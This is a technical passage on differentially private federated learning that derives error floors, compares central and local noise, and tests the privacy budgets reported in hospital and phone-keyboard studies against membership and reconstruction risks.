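1. Average over the noise. The noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the middle term and adds (Lλ²/2)·dσ²C²/M² to the last one.
2. Choose λ no larger than 1/L. Each round then lowers the loss by at least (λ/2)‖∇F‖², apart from the noise term.
3. Add up all T rounds. The loss can't fall by more than F₀ in total, so the average of ‖∇F‖² over the rounds is at most 2F₀/(λT) + Lλ·dσ²C²/M².
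4. Insert σ² = T/(2ρ). The bound becomes

2F₀/(λT) + λT · LdC²/(2ρM²).

The first term is the optimisation error, which falls as training goes on. The second is the error from privacy noise, and at a fixed budget it rises with the number of rounds. Both depend on the product λT. The best choice of this product makes the two terms equal, and the bound is then

2√(LF₀) · C√d/(M√ρ).

Running more rounds doesn't lower this floor. Doubling the rounds and halving the step size, for example, leaves the bound unchanged. The floor falls only with more clients, a larger privacy budget, a smaller model or a smaller clipping norm.

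The table gives the bound on the squared gradient length for the million-parameter model with C = 1 and LF₀ = 1. Gradients can't be longer than 1 here, so the bound is useful only if it is well below 1.

| Clients per round | ρ | Floor for the squared gradient | Rounds needed to reach it with λ = 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 (no guarantee) | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 200 |
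| 100,000 | 100 | 0.002 | 2,000 |

The calculation gives an upper bound on the error, so the error may be smaller on an easy problem, as the averaging example suggests. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives a more detailed analysis for clients that add their own noise. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the noise term in its bound also rises with the number of rounds and leaves an error that longer training can't remove.

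### What clipping and unlike clients add

The derivation assumed that clipping introduces no bias, that every client takes part in every round, and that each sends the exact gradient on all its data after a single step, but none of these assumptions holds in real training.

Clipping can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose three clients have gradients of 4, −1 and −1 for some parameter. The average is 0.67, so the server should lower the parameter. Clipping to C = 1 changes the gradients to 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33, so the server raises the parameter instead. This error remains even without noise, and it tends to hurt clients with unusual data, because clipping shrinks their large gradients the most.

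*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) includes clipping in its convergence bound, whereas many earlier analyses left clipping out or assumed it never took effect. The bound applies to models whose parameters must stay on a curved surface, and it covers any number of local steps and participating clients. Besides the noise term, it has a term for differences between clients, which clipping makes worse, and a floor from the systematic error of clipping. A larger clipping threshold C lowers this floor but requires more noise for the same privacy budget, so C needs tuning.

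McMahan and colleagues found that any C from 10 to 20 worked about equally well in their model. Reducing C and the noise together helped late in training, and it left the privacy cost of each round unchanged. After 4,885 rounds, lowering C from at least 10 to 7.9 gave better results than continuing with the old settings.

It can be hard to tell whether clipping or noise is making a model perform poorly. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) measured the share of updates that clipping shortened as the privacy budget became tighter. On larger and more uniform datasets, clipping seemed to account for most of the loss in performance. On a small dataset of sonar readings, the share stayed at about 45% while the model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.40, which suggests that noise caused the drop.

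When clients have different data, training for many steps before replying adds further error. Suppose hospital A's loss is θ² and hospital B's is 9(θ − 1)². The sum is lowest at θ = 0.9. If each hospital trains to its own minimum, they send back 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. Shorter local training reduces this error but takes more rounds, and with more rounds each one needs more noise for the same privacy budget.

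Random batches and partial participation also add sampling noise to the gradient. Unlike privacy noise, sampling noise doesn't have to grow with the number of rounds, so a smaller step size can average it away.

### The price of local noise

Everything so far assumed one dose of noise for the whole sum. With local noise, the sum contains M independent full doses, so the noise in the average has standard deviation σC/√M instead of σC/M. It is √M times larger, and the ratio becomes

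√(d/M) · √(T/(2ρ)).

For 100,000 clients at ρ = 1, this raises the ratio from 0.16 to 50. Matching the central version would take M² clients, or ten billion. With four hospitals, the ratio only doubles, since √4 = 2, and it rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the record-level example above.

Distributing the noise across clients avoids the penalty as long as the other clients add their shares. In *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026), the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the number of clients.

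The extra noise strengthens privacy against an outsider who sees only the averaged model. That model contains the noise of all M clients, so ρ against the outsider is M times smaller than ρ against the server.

Local noise also changes how many people a project needs. Bhowmick and colleagues cite results showing that, in the worst case, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of about

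d / min(ε, ε²).

For a million parameters, this is a factor of a million at ε = 1 and 125,000 at ε = 8. One way to understand this factor is to treat ε as a limit on communication. A client with a local budget of ε can reveal only about ε bits of information about its record, while the server is trying to learn d numbers.

A second explanation concerns easy problems, in which a typical record hardly affects the answer. A trusted server can therefore add little noise. But a client working alone has to make its record indistinguishable from every other possible record, including rare ones with a large effect, so it adds the same heavy noise however easy the problem is.

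This is why Bhowmick and colleagues accept a large local ε. When ε is close to d, the penalty almost vanishes and reconstruction may still be hard. If an update is equally likely to point in any direction, any private version of it with ε up to about d differs from it by an average distance comparable to the update's length. Real updates are more predictable, and the earlier results on effective dimension suggest replacing d with s in this argument, which gives a much smaller safe budget.

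Budgets may also differ between clients. In Xu, Zhang and Huang's analysis, the noise variance a client needs grows with the number of times the server selects it. They propose selecting clients with looser budgets more often, because these clients' updates are less noisy. This made models more accurate, but it also shifts the training objective towards those clients' data, so the method has to balance the two effects.

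### Statistical limits for federated learning

Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, prove a limit on what any method can achieve, whereas the floor derived above limits only what one kind of proof can guarantee. In their setting, m clients hold N records in total, and each client protects its individual records against the server with a μ-Gaussian guarantee. The aim is to estimate d parameters, with error measured as the average squared distance from the true values.

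Their lower bound has a simple interpretation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a client with n records contributes as much information as

min(n, n²μ²/d)

records would without privacy. Take a hospital with 300 patients, a model with 100 parameters and μ = 0.27, which corresponds to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The hospital's data are worth about 66 patients. The full 300 would count only if the hospital had at least d/μ², or about 1,400, patients. Privacy is therefore nearly free for large hospitals with small models and very expensive for small ones.

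For clients of equal size, the best achievable error is approximately

d/N + md²/(N²μ²).

The first term is the ordinary error from having only N records, and the second is the error added by privacy. The factor m in the second term would be absent if records didn't have to be hidden from the server. Since the error is a squared distance, this factor agrees with the √M penalty for local noise.

Rounds matter much less here than in the general calculation. Auddy and colleagues assume strong convexity, meaning the expected loss is bowl-shaped with a minimum curvature. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so the number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the data size, and the extra noise increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. The error added by privacy also falls with the square of the number of records, while the error floor in the general calculation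 falls only in inverse proportion to M.

Training for too many rounds increases the model's error. In simulated logistic regressions, the error first fell as the number of rounds grew, then rose. At μ = 2, it climbed well above the non-private error after about 100 rounds. An engineer must choose the number of rounds in advance, because the noise in the first round depends on it.

Using too few rounds can also increase the model's error. Ordinary federated averaging, in which clients train alone and the server averages the results, has an additional error of m²d²/N². This error comes from the bias of models trained on small datasets, which averaging doesn't remove. It appears even when all clients draw their records from the same population. When Auddy and colleagues split 20,000 records among more and more clients, the error of federated averaging rose sharply. Their method, FedNewton, adds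 one round of correction based on the curvature of the loss. It comes close to the best achievable error in two rounds if the number of clients is well below N^(2/3).

In their experiments, Auddy and colleagues set the clipping norm from the lengths of the clients' actual gradients. This leaks a little information, which they don't count against the privacy budget. They acknowledge the leak and suggest reserving a tenth of μ for choosing the norm.

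Auddy and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss isn't bowl-shaped. Its upper bounds also require each client to have more records than the model has parameters, up to a constant factor. For a model with a million parameters, each hospital would need scans from on the order of a million patients, which no hospital has.

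## What budgets federated models have needed, and what those budgets protect

The theory doesn't cover neural networks, so projects find the budget they need by training at several noise levels and checking which models are still useful. Most published measurements come from small simulated consortia. Phone keyboards are the main exception, and their budgets mean something quite different.

### Small consortia

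In *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques*, Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller (2026) split CIFAR-10 among three clients and trained a small image classifier with 83,126 parameters. Each client ran DP-SGD on its own images, so the guarantee is record-level and also holds against the server. Training stopped once accuracy had improved by less than 0.1% for ten rounds in a row. The table gives the total ε at that point, with δ set to one divided by the number of records, the largest value δ should take.

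| σ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε at convergence | 117,000 | 14,700 | 1,090 | 54 | 12.5 | 6.6 |

Wang and colleagues report an ε above 10⁸ for every σ below 0.05, which looks too high for values just below 0.05. Halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised ε eightfold, and halving it again to 0.025 would raise ε to about a million at the same rate. The difference hardly matters for patients, because both values of ε are too large to guarantee their records any meaningful privacy.

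Wang and colleagues found that budgets below 1,000 reduced accuracy too much, and that budgets between 1,000 and 100,000 kept accuracy high while stopping some of the attacks. Accuracy ranged from about 25% to 63% across all the defences and data splits in the study. At σ = 0.1, each of the four gradient inversion attacks they tried succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts. None of the four uses a trained image generator, so these low success rates are weak evidence of safety. By the standard conversion, an ε of 1,000 corresponds to a ρ of about 800. At that ρ, an informed attacker can be certain about membership, and the information limit rules out a good reconstruction only if the images vary in thousands of independent directions.

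For projects that want strong privacy without much loss of accuracy, Wang and colleagues recommend alternating noisy rounds with encrypted rounds that add no noise. At σ = 1 this reached about 54% accuracy, against 56% for the best configuration on the same data split. The encryption hides updates from the server, but the clients decrypt the resulting model, and because some rounds add no noise, the finished model has no finite ε. They acknowledge that no formal framework combines the two protections into one guarantee.

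*A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction* (Tertulino and Alencar, 2026) simulated five hospitals with 30,000 synthetic patients. A small network predicted high or low risk from age, two blood pressures, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Each hospital ran DP-SGD with σ = 1 for 100 rounds, which came to about 94,000 noisy steps and ε ≈ 13.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of high-risk patients it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, was 0.84 without noise, 0.78 at ε ≈ 13.4 and 0.65 at ε ≈ 6.6. Real diagnosis would probably be harder, because fixed clinical thresholds determined the synthetic labels.

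The ε of 13.4 assumes a hospital of average size, with 6,000 patients. The smallest hospital, a geriatric centre, has 1,270, so each of its patients is almost five times as likely to be in any given batch. With the same batch size and number of passes through the data, ε there is roughly 30, so its patients have much weaker protection.

Tertulino and Alencar say that budgets between 10 and 15 prevent reconstruction attacks, but this is doubtful for records of only six values, which have an effective dimension of at most six. Gaussian noise that just meets ε = 13.4 has a ρ of about 3.2. If the values behaved like independent Gaussians, the guarantee would rule out relative errors below about 0.34. If ε is defined for adding or removing a patient, as it usually is for DP-SGD, ρ for replacing one is four times as large and the limit drops to about 0.01. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out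 a close reconstruction, although this doesn't show that anyone could achieve one.

In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) tried to hide each hospital's entire contribution. They trained a network with 33 million parameters to outline brain tumours, using scans of 1,251 patients from 33 hospitals. Six hospitals took part in each of 20 rounds. At ε = 10 per round, or 200 in total, the overlap with the true outlines was about the same as without noise. At ε = 1 per round, or 20 in total, the overlap scores for the three tumour regions fell from 0.67, 0.69 and 0.79 to 0.64, 0.53 and 0.53.

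These results are surprisingly good, and the guarantee behind them is not solid. If the noise for ε = 10 covered one hospital's influence on all 33 million parameters, the noise vector would be more than 450 times as long as the largest possible average update. The model could hardly have learned anything. There are two likely explanations:

- Khan and colleagues estimated how far one hospital can move the result by simulating a replacement, and they set the noise from that estimate. They also derive a cautious upper bound, four times the clipping norm, but they don't scale the noise to it.
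- Their totals cover a single weight tensor (one block of the model's parameters), and the network has 95 layers. If each layer has one such tensor, simple addition turns the total of 20 into 1,900.

Each hospital takes part in only about four of the 20 rounds, so a more careful count could lower the total ε again. But the stated ε is not a proven guarantee as long as the noise is based on the estimate rather than the derived bound.

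*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) tabulates more than 70 earlier studies, and this wider literature has the same problem of scale. Record-level experiments mostly simulate between 3 and 100 clients, with ε from 0.01 to 100. Client-level experiments reach much larger populations. McMahan and colleagues' language model had up to 763,430 users, with ε between 2.0 and 4.6, and a later image model had up to 9.9 million clients, with ε between 10 and 20.

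### Keyboards on millions of phones

Google's keyboard is the best-documented case of client-level privacy in a real product. In 2022 Google announced a Spanish next-word model trained for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round. Each phone could take part at most once a day. The guarantee covered everything a phone contributed, with ρ = 0.81, or ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In 2023, Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty keyboard models with ρ between 0.2 and 2.

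At ρ = 0.2, no attack on the released models can be more than 62% accurate in telling whether a phone took part. At ρ = 2, the limit is 84%. The ε of 8.9 protects all of a person's typing on the device, while the heart study's similar ε of 13.4 protects only one record.

The keyboard guarantee depends more on trust, however, because the server adds the noise. A phone's owner has to trust Google to add it and to discard the version without noise. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which still gives the server the sum of the phones' updates.

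### What lets a project use less noise

Cohort size matters most. Suppose a model has a million parameters, ρ is 0.81 and each client joins only one round, so that σ is 0.79. The noise vector is then about 12% as long as the largest possible average update with 6,500 phones per round, and about 130 times as long with six hospitals.

The error floor from the previous section shows how other choices compare. It was proportional to √(F₀d/ρ)/M, where F₀ is the distance between the model's starting loss and its lowest possible loss. To keep the floor fixed, a project therefore needs

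ρ ∝ F₀ · d / M².

Doubling the number of clients per round cuts the necessary ρ to a quarter. Training only a small part of the model lowers d, so freezing 90% of the parameters would cut the necessary ρ to a tenth, as long as the remaining 10% can still learn the task. Pretraining on public data lowers F₀, because training on the private data starts closer to its goal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues credit public pretraining with helping their keyboard models reach high accuracy. With public pretraining, the privacy guarantee covers only the private data, and the public data may also contain personal details.

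Correlating the noise across rounds also helps. Suppose that the server draws fresh Gaussian noise zₜ in every round and adds zₜ − 0.9zₜ₋₁ to the sum of the updates. Each round then cancels nine tenths of the previous round's noise. After T rounds, the total noise in the model is

z_T + 0.1·(z₁ + … + z_{T−1}).

An observer who knows the scheme can undo the cancellation by combining the outputs of several rounds. The remaining noise is independent, but each client's contribution also reappears in later rounds, at 0.9 of its original strength, then 0.81, and so on. The contribution and its later copies together have 2.3 times the norm of the original, so the noise must be 2.3 times as large for the same privacy. Even with this increase, the total noise over 500 rounds has about a quarter of the standard deviation that independent noise would have at the same privacy level.

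If a phone joins again 100 rounds later, the first echo has almost disappeared, so the two contributions barely overlap. This is one reason a minimum gap between a phone's rounds is useful. Hospitals that join every round don't get this benefit. Their echoes add up, the noise has to be ten times as large, and the scheme ends up slightly worse than independent noise.

The server can make better use of the noisy updates without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it processes them after the noise has been added. In the heart study, plain averaging reached an F1 score of 0.72 at ε ≈ 13.4. Tertulino and Alencar's server instead ran Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past updates and adjusts the step size for each parameter, and reached 0.78. The step sizes probably explain most of the gain, since FedAdagrad, which adjusts them without a running average, reached 0.76. Tertulino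 and Alencar attribute the gain to the running average, which they describe as filtering out the noise, but a running average only delays each round's noise, which still enters the model in full over the following rounds.

### Loose noise inside a tighter guarantee

None of these methods removes the √M penalty for adding noise on each device. In 2018, Bhowmick and colleagues proposed accepting very weak noise on the device and relying on a second layer of protection.

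The second layer is the small central ε, which protects the shared model against a well-informed outsider. The noise added on the device only has to stop an insider, such as a curious employee who reads each phone's message, from reconstructing the phone's data.

Each round then works as follows:

1. The phone trains the model on its own data and splits its update into a direction and a length.
2. It replaces the direction with a random one. With probability p, it draws from the directions whose cosine with the true one is at least γ, and otherwise from all the rest. Together, γ and p determine the local ε for the direction.
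3. It rounds the length to one of a few levels and sometimes reports a wrong level, at a cost of ε = 10.
4. The server shortens every message to a fixed maximum length, adds them up, and adds Gaussian noise. This noise gives the central guarantee for the model.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, the model had 3.3 million parameters. At a local ε of 500, γ was 0.017, so a phone's message was nearly perpendicular to its true update. The message still contains a lot of information, because two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0006. Averaging many messages recovers a usable direction.

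Unlike Gaussian noise, the randomised directions satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, so the limit on reconstruction holds for every message a phone could send.

| Task | Starting model | Trainable parameters | Local ε for the direction | Central ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random | 3.3 million | 50 to 500 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.1 million | 100 to 5,000 | 1.76 |
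| Next word in Reddit comments | Pretrained on Wikipedia | 13.4 million | 100 to 10,000 | 3 |

Another experiment adapted an ImageNet model to 100 classes of Flickr photographs, training only the last two layers, with a local ε between 50 and 5,000. Accuracy was close to that of non-private training at the largest ε and considerably lower at the smallest. In a simulated logistic regression with 500 parameters and 100,000 records, any local ε below about 63 left the model no better than guessing.

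Bhowmick and colleagues' central differential privacy figures are for a hypothetical deployment with a population of 10 million people and larger batches than the 200 or fewer clients per round in their experiments. McMahan and colleagues had already found that scaling up the batch barely changes accuracy, so the assumption is reasonable, but a hospital consortium can't make the same assumption.

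### Do insiders know little?

The weak inner layer's protection depends on the insider starting with little information. Even then, at the budgets in the table, the protection is weaker than it sounds.

Take an insider who considers every possible image equally likely, including pure static. Bhowmick and colleagues limit the chance that the insider's guess has a cosine of at least a with the true image. For an image with k values, the chance is at most about

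e^ε · (1 − a²)^((k−1)/2) / (2a√k).

Each CIFAR-10 image in the experiment had 1,728 values. At a local ε of 1,000, the bound rules out only reconstructions with a cosine similarity above about 0.83. At 5,000, it rules out only those above 0.998, which are nearly perfect copies. The bound therefore does little to rule out a blurry but recognisable picture.

A real insider also knows that photographs don't look like random noise. In the formula, prior knowledge adds directly to ε. An employee with a shortlist of ten candidate images starts with κ = 1/10, and even the smallest budget in the table gives no useful limit against this attacker. An image generator gives less specific prior knowledge, but Schwethelm and colleagues' diffusion attack used one to produce close copies of faces at a ρ of around 200, for images with nearly 200,000 values. A phone company employee can easily obtain such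 a generator.

Bhowmick and colleagues recognise that text is easier to guess than images. They advise that only phones that hold many varied messages take part, and that the local ε stay at a small fraction of m, the number of distinct items, such as words, on a phone. Each client in their Reddit experiment held 1,000 sentences, which contain perhaps a few thousand different words, so the budgets of 2,500 and 10,000 don't follow this advice.

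Each local ε also covers only one message. A phone that joins ten rounds at ε = 500 has a total ε of 5,000. The insider in this design only reads messages, but a malicious server can change the model to make them more revealing.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) build on the same assumption in *sqSGD*. Each phone rounds every number in its update to one of a few levels, which reduces communication, and randomises the result with a large local ε. The researchers argue that protection against membership inference is too pessimistic a goal, because the attacker must already have the true record and only uses the phone's message to check it. Their argument is often fair for typed text but much less convincing for hospitals, where an insurer who already has a patient's scan is an ordinary attacker.

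The outer guarantee would be worth having even without the inner one, and the inner noise is a useful extra against casual onlookers.

### The dispute over large budgets

Bhowmick and colleagues themselves call the local guarantee "almost vacuous" as a limit on membership inference when ε is much larger than 1. Other researchers reject large budgets for this reason. Tertulino and Alencar, for example, say an ε above 20 offers little advantage over simply obscuring the data.

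Cairney-Leeming and colleagues report that Cyffers (2025) takes the opposite view, that larger budgets should not be dismissed in favour of protection without any certificate. They also cite some evidence for this, a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues in which differential privacy with budgets well above 1,000 could outperform heuristic defences against membership attacks.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare a large ε with different alternatives. Noise with a large ε is better than no noise, or than a defence tested only against earlier attacks, because no later attack can weaken its guarantee. But a project that could recruit more clients, start from a public model or train fewer parameters could offer a stronger guarantee than a large ε provides.

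Advocates and critics of large privacy budgets also disagree about what a guarantee is for, since a large budget can limit data reconstruction without hiding who took part in training. Advocates need to state which harm they mean to prevent, and the critics are right that ε alone doesn't specify it.

Another response is to weaken the definition of privacy. Ordinary differential privacy requires hiding the replacement of a record with any other record. Definitions such as ball differential privacy require this only for replacements within some distance r of the original. If moving a record by r changes its gradient by at most Br, the noise has to cover a shift of Br instead of 2C. When Br is a tenth of 2C, the same noise gives a ρ 100 times smaller.

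A guarantee that covers only records within a distance r of each other protects details, such as which of several similar faces appeared in a photograph. It doesn't hide whether the photograph showed a face at all, and it doesn't limit membership inference. Someone must also choose r and a measure of distance under which nearby records look similar to a person. The resulting small privacy budget ρ can't be compared with an ordinary one, so publishing it without r would mislead patients more than openly reporting a large ordinary budget.

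### Two budgets as risks

Patients could understand these budgets more easily as chances of harm. The table below gives those chances for Gaussian noise at ρ = 1, near the middle of the range for Google's keyboard models, and at ρ = 100, still well below the budgets that Wang and colleagues found most practical. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these convert to ε = 7.8 and ε = 168. The attacker knows every record except the one under attack. The reconstruction rows are for records with s independent Gaussian values, and a relative error of 1 is no better than guessing the average record.

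| Risk | ρ = 1 | ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy in telling whether a record was used (guessing gives 50%) | 76% | over 99.99% |
| Highest share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 18% | over 99.99% |
| Record with s = 3,072: smallest average relative error | over 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Record with s = 3,072: highest chance of a relative error below one half | negligible | below 10⁻²² |
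| Record with s = 50: smallest average relative error | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Record with s = 50: highest chance of a relative error below one half | about 5% | no useful limit |

At ρ = 1, all three targets have some protection. Membership inference is better than guessing but unreliable, and the attacker has at most a 5% chance of reconstructing even the 50-value record to within half its variance. Without access to the model, that chance would be about 0.1%.

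At ρ = 100, the attacker knows who took part. The guarantee still protects a record with 3,072 independent values from reconstruction, but no longer protects one with 50. The attack on linear regression would be expected to reach a relative error of the order of s/ρ, or one half up to a constant, so the attacker might recover anything between a rough outline and a near-perfect copy of the 50-value record. A list of laboratory results is closer to the 50-value record than a photograph is, but a photograph is also close to it if the attacker has a good generator.

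The reconstruction rows define ρ by replacing a record, so a published ρ defined by adding or removing a record must be multiplied by four before it is compared with them. This conversion lowers the smallest average error from 0.96 to 0.85 for the 50-value record at a published ρ of 1, and from 0.94 to 0.77 for the 3,072-value record at a published ρ of 100.
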